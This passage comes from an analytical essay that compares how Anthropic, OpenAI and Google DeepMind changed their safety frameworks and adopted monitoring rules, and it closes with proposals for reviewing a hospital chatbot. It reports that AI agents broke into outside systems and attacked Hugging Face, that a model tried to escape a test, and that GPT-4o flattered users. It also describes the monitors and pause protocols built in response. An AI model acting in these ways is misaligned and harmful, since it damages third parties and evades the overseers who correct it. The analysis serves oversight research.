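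| Google DeepMind | "Periodic" assessments, of no stated frequency, for models that might evade oversight | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version whose new abilities could undermine the case for its safety | It can change the level that sets off an alert after a model has reached it |

All three specify when the company must consider its models' risks, which is useful, but not what share of customers' conversations it will review.

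Anthropic has the best-documented record of changing its promises, largely because it publishes the changes. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In October 2024 it admitted finishing its latest round three days late and extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the delay had improved the tests and that the short interval led to rushed work.

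Anthropic therefore loosened the promise just after it had begun to constrain the company. The three-day delay was trivial, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was putting off bad results. Its explanation is also reasonable, since a rushed test can miss a danger that a careful one would find. But an extra three months is a long extension after a three-day delay, and a company that was avoiding bad news could give the same explanation.

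Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. It had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and it replaced this promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had become difficult. Developers are most likely to break a promise like this when it matters most, so admitting early that one can't keep it has some merit, but outsiders who had relied on Anthropic's promise no longer have it.

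Anthropic has so far kept its newer promise to publish regular risk reports. The first came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit. The second disclosed both the filters that hadn't run and the agents that nobody had monitored, so publishing on a schedule does seem to have brought out some unwelcome facts. But the filters were still off for contractors when the February report appeared, and they stayed off for about two more months.

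The August report also had a convenient cut-off of 15 July, nine days before Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. On 8 July Anthropic had changed its policy to let a report's coverage end up to 30 days before publication. It didn't yet know of the break-ins, so it can't have made the change to hide them, and it announced them separately on 30 July. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that a month's delay now seemed quite long, given the pace of AI.

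OpenAI's most demanding promise, made in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level. By 18 August it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

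OpenAI seems to have kept the spirit of its promise, at considerable sacrifice, but it is hard to tell whether it met the exact terms. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security while much of the rest remained paused. The framework allows work to continue only if OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, and it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development. OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement whether the stricter security met that standard. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it began by the 4th, before OpenAI had made its determination about Astra. In that case, OpenAI paused on its own judgement rather than because its rule required it.

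On the day it described the pause, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It wants the new version to cover training as well as release, which would make it stricter. The current version already lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

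In its first framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training progress. By version 2.0, the company had dropped these intervals and intended only to test its most powerful models "regularly". Because that word sets no deadline, nobody can say whether the company has kept this promise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the current version an improvement overall but notes that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

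### The rules that followed the attacks

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted monitoring rules that are more specific than anything in these frameworks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during a test or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

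If these find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. The new rule makes stopping the default. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

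The rule still depends on people recognising a real alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's staff sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer than they should have been. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A second reviewer would also help. If each of two reviewers wrongly dismisses 30% of real alarms, and their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss only 9%.

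Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Some outside organisations test its models without the usual hacking safeguards, and Anthropic has asked them to monitor every run continuously and stop any that goes beyond its agreed scope.

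All this takes money, time and staff. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. It won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though that effort began in April, before the incidents came to light.

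These costs make the new rules a more credible sign of concern, but also more tempting to cut. A company under pressure to release a model could save a lot of computing by exempting a few training runs that seem safe. Most of the new rules cover testing and training inside the companies, so they would do little for patients who use a hospital's chatbot.

### Failures that nobody planned for

The most serious objection to fixed rules is that they catch only the problems someone anticipated. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so following a fixed list of tests more faithfully would not have caught the problem. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, one reason it gave was that they "may miss emerging risks". OpenAI likewise warns that future incidents may not resemble the attack on Hugging Face.

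The objection applies much more to a fixed list of faults than to a fixed amount of reviewing. A nurse who reads 300 random conversations and asks whether each would worry a doctor can notice a kind of failure that no one has named. The hospital could also set aside a fixed number of reviewing hours, perhaps a fifth of the total, for whatever the reviewers find strange.

Random samples are likely to miss rare disasters. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, the hospital would have to read about three million. To catch such faults, it needs patient complaints, warnings from other hospitals that use the same model, and automated monitors that check every conversation. These methods have to change as the dangers do, so fixing them in advance would be harmful.

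A company can keep this flexibility without making monitoring easy to avoid if its rules are easier to tighten than to loosen. Any reviewer could enlarge a sample or add a check the same day. To shrink a sample, lengthen an interval or raise the threshold for an alarm, the company would have to publish its reasons, get approval from someone outside the product team and wait 90 days. Anthropic could still have moved from three months to six under such a rule, since its reasons would have been just as good 90 days later. But a manager could not use a rule change to avoid reading next week's complaints, because the existing checks would continue during the wait.
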